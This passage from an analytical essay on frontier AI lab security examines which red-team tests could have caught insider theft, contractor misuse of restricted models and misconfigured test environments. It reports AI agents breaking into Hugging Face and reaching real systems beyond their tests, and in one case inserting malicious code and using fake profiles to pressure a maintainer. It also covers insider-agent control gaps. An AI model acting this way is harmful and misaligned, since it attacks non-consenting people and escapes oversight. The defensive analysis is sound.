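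A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge overturned the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stood. Ding received a prison sentence of one year minus a day, two years of supervised release, a $2,500 fine and an order to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The case is therefore better evidence about employees with a commercial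 motive than about state operations.

A red team could have used Ding's route, but his pace would be hard to reproduce. He uploaded about ten files a week, so testers matching him would move only about 120 of the 500 files in a twelve-week exercise. If they moved all 500 in one night, they might set off an alarm that Ding never triggered, and Google would wrongly conclude that it could catch a thief like him. The testers would also need the access of a real engineer in that job, because Ding was allowed to read what he stole. Anthropic's 2025 security standard would not cover an engineer with comparable access to the systems that process the company's weights.

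The case also suggests a test of the investigators. Testers could leave traces of a large transfer from several months ago, then make a small, easily noticed one. If the security team deals with the small transfer and closes the investigation, it has repeated what happened at Google between 8 and 29 December. In a simpler test, one tester uses another's badge while its owner logs in from somewhere else, and both wait to see whether anyone contacts them.

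### Contractors and suppliers

The breach involving Claude Mythos Preview combined weaknesses at several companies. Anthropic had released the model only to selected users because of its hacking ability. Hackers had tampered with LiteLLM, an open-source tool. According to Tom's Hardware, a second group used that tampering to break into Mercor, which recruits people to give feedback on AI models, and allegedly stole about 4 terabytes of data. The stolen files revealed how Anthropic named and stored earlier models.

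In April 2026, members of a private chat group used this knowledge to guess where Mythos Preview was. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that they got in on the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release. The group reportedly did not use the model for attacks, but it still had access when the story appeared. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

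Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes a case that may or may not be connected. According to The Next Web, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets a program use a model. They used the key to access models outside their assigned work. This access remained available for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it included Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous questions about biology. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April, contained it within 90 minutes and shut off the access the same day. The contractors did not take model weights, reach customer data or breach Anthropic's core networks.

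The 90-minute response was fast, but if the route was open for three weeks, it accounted for only 0.3% of that time. Halving the time to detection would have saved more than ten days, compared with 45 minutes from halving the response time.

The people in this case worked for outside vendors, but the flaw was in what Anthropic calls "our human feedback platforms". From May 2025 to April 2026, an internal setting also switched off the biology filters on those platforms, along with the logging that would have sent suspicious conversations to a reviewer. About 50,000 people had access. Anthropic later had a model check every message they had sent. Staff then read the 62 flagged conversations that could not be attributed to Anthropic's own teams or to deliberate red-teaming, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

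Anthropic admits that its February Risk Report did not treat the feedback platforms as a source of risk. A red team would probably have missed them too, because a company lists the targets based on where it thinks the risks are. One remedy is to have testers first find every place from which anyone can use an unreleased model, and compare their list with the company's. Anthropic believes that similar problems it doesn't know about are now more likely.

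Using a valid key sets off no alarm, so a lab has to detect misuse from behaviour. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic wants to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly to catch people who attack customers with stolen accounts or keys. It had caught several such attacks only by looking across multiple requests. A lab can test its detection with little effort by giving testers a contractor's key and counting the days until someone asks what they are doing.

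*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of models that companies use internally, mentions two other lapses that involved no attacker. In March 2026, a wrong setting in Anthropic's web publishing system revealed information about Mythos Preview before the company intended. Later that month, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent. Mistakes like these can appear on any day, so an annual exercise is a poor way to catch them, and an automatic check before each publication is much better.

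The same essay puts the security of frontier developers at roughly SL3, RAND's level for stopping criminal gangs and insiders, but calls Anthropic's lapses signs of a low baseline. These judgements are consistent only because RAND's levels are about protecting weights, and a lab can guard its weights well and still let a contractor use the model.

### Test environments as a way out, and in

In July 2026, OpenAI's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents were the likely attackers. METR counted about 1,200 agents in the test, of which about 700 took part in the attack, although all were supposed to be isolated from one another.

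OpenAI blamed weaknesses in the test environment, especially its outside connections and permissions, according to teiss' *OpenAI’s Hugging Face incident raises fresh questions about AI security testing*. OpenAI has since added safeguards, and Hugging Face has strengthened its own controls.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and on 30 July reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were running without their safeguards against hacking, and a wrong setting in an outside company's test environment had connected them to the internet (Anthropic). The earliest incident dates from April and went unnoticed for about three months, according to the Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman who has questioned the company. Casar complains that Anthropic has not said which period, models and kinds of test the runs cover,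 so nobody outside the company can tell whether the list of incidents is complete.

Occasional spot checks would probably have missed the three incidents. If each took place in a single run, a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had a 2% chance of including at least one of them. A 95% chance would have required reading about 89,000 runs. Checking the connection itself is far easier. An escape program like the one RAND recommends at SL4 could have exposed the wrong setting before the first test began.

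That check would not have helped in another case. AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking test, and on 4 August it reported that agents running on the model had acted against real people and organisations. According to the Office of Rep. Casar, one agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake profiles to pressure the person in charge of it. The internet connection worked as intended, so the missing protection was a limit on what the agents could do with it, or someone able to stop them in time. Rehearsing the test on a simulated internet could have revealed the problem without harming strangers.

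In ordinary red-teaming, written permission protects testers only while they stay within the agreed scope, and the threat of prosecution gives them a strong reason to do so. An AI agent has no such reason, and the people it attacks outside the scope never agreed to be tested.

Outside testing can also give attackers a way in. Evaluators often need models without safeguards, and every account, connection and employee at an outside firm is another target. Anthropic conceded in its August report that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, even just as a red-teamer, and used the models from there. RAND's experts thought that only states had much chance of placing a candidate at a technology company, so the models may have been much easier to reach through the vendors than through the lab.

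Outside tests are still worth running, since AISI's test revealed how the model behaves when nothing restrains it, but labs and evaluators should decide who is responsible for the environment. If the evaluator runs the test on its own machines, the lab depends on the evaluator's security. If the lab runs the test, it can watch what the evaluators try, which makes them less independent. Either way, the contract can name the person who checks the outside connections before each run. Anthropic now asks evaluators for a more thorough check, in which they first let the model look for holes in the environment.

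### AI agents as insiders

RAND's elite red team plays the insider as a disloyal employee. AI agents that write code and repair systems inside a lab also hold credentials, and some have wide access. *Closing the AI Security Gap* therefore argues that companies should treat their internal models as possible insiders. Its main concern is models without safeguards and those that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave, because these rarely leave the company and outsiders hardly ever examine them. It recommends that companies list all such models and record which internal systems each can reach. Zvi's list of incidents from Anthropic's August report includes a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

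The July incidents reveal little about how often an agent doing ordinary work would act against the lab using it. The agents in those incidents had their safeguards off and had been told to hack something. OpenAI says the model that attacked Hugging Face was pursuing its assigned goal in an unintended way, not trying to escape. An agent that repairs faults in a lab's software has a different task and usually keeps its safeguards.

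The motive hardly matters for the design of a test, though. If an agent's account can reach the weights, they can be taken by an agent that misunderstands its task, an agent that a stranger has hijacked, or a person who has stolen the agent's key. Motive does matter when the lab decides how much to spend on removing that access.

Some protections against human insiders don't work as well against agents. Background checks are useless, and a rule that two people must approve any access to the weights becomes weaker if agents do the approving. Suppose one agent at Tarnfield, the imaginary lab, requests access and a second reviews the request. If both run on the same model, the argument that misled the first may well mislead the second. In the Hugging Face attack, more than half of the agents joined in.

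Tarnfield can test this by giving its red team the account of the agent that repairs faults, with the agent's normal permissions. The testers try to reach the file next to the weights, first by typing commands themselves, then by feeding the agent misleading error reports. The first attempt shows what the account can reach, and the second shows whether false reports can lead the agent to access the file. Tarnfield should also record how long the security staff take to notice, and whether they can switch the agent off without stopping much of the company's work.

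### Which tests could have found these weaknesses

The last two columns of the table are the author's own judgement. None of the companies or investigators made this comparison.

| Incident | How it came to light | Test most likely to find the weakness | Within an exercise of ordinary scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's forum, 2023 | Not public | Exercise with research discussions as a target | Partly; testers might pass through the forum |
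| Ding's uploads at Google, 2022–2023 | An alert, then a tip | Slow insider exercise with an engineer's real access | Partly; the route but not the pace |
| Chat group's use of Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Press report | Exercise that starts from a contractor's account with a supplier's leaked files | No |
| Contractors' API key, spring 2026 | Outside tip | Penetration test or bug bounty on the feedback platforms | No |
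| Anthropic's accidental leaks, March 2026 | Not stated | Automatic check before each publication | Only if the leak happened during the exercise |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026 | The victim's disclosure | Escape test from inside the test environment | No |
| Anthropic's misconfigured tests, from April 2026 | Anthropic's review after OpenAI's disclosure | Program that tries to reach the internet before each run | No |
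| AISI's test of Mythos 5, reported August 2026 | AISI's report | Rehearsal on a simulated internet | No |

An exercise of ordinary scope would have missed five of the eight incidents and covered the other three only in part or by luck. Most of the tests better suited to these incidents also cost less than a twelve-week attack by an outside firm. It is just as worrying that in at least four cases (second column) the developer learned of the problem, or of its full extent, from an outsider.

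### What the cases leave out

A lab would be making a mistake if, because of this table alone, it stopped attacking its own network and spent the money on suppliers and test environments. A weakness that a red team finds and the lab repairs never causes an incident. Suppose Tarnfield starts with 20 serious weaknesses inside the scope of its exercises and five outside it. The testers find 18 of the 20, and Tarnfield repairs them, leaving two inside the scope and five outside. If attackers use the remaining weaknesses equally often, 71% of the incidents will come from outside the scope. Outsiders would conclude that the testers had looked in the wrong place, although 80% of the original weaknesses were inside the scope.

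Known breaches also exclude thefts that nobody noticed, which may be the most serious. Ding's uploads stayed hidden for more than a year at a company with large security teams, and a state intelligence service would probably be more careful. The lack of a known theft of weights is therefore only mildly reassuring. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that somebody has stolen a certain model, and that such a theft would have a 30% chance of becoming public. Hearing nothing should lower the estimate to about 15%.

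Companies also differ in what they disclose. Anthropic or its models appear in five of the eight rows, partly because the company reported several of these problems itself. xAI and DeepSeek do not appear in the table, but this is not evidence that their security is better.

A breach also doesn't prove that a company had run no tests. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had already carried out red-team exercises, and the contractors still got their key the following spring. The exercises may not have covered the feedback platforms, or the testers may have missed the flaw. Or they may have reported it and nobody fixed it in time, as happened with the outdated software at the infrastructure operator that CISA attacked. These explanations call for different remedies, and a company could help readers choose between them by stating in its incident report whether and when testers had attacked the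 same route.
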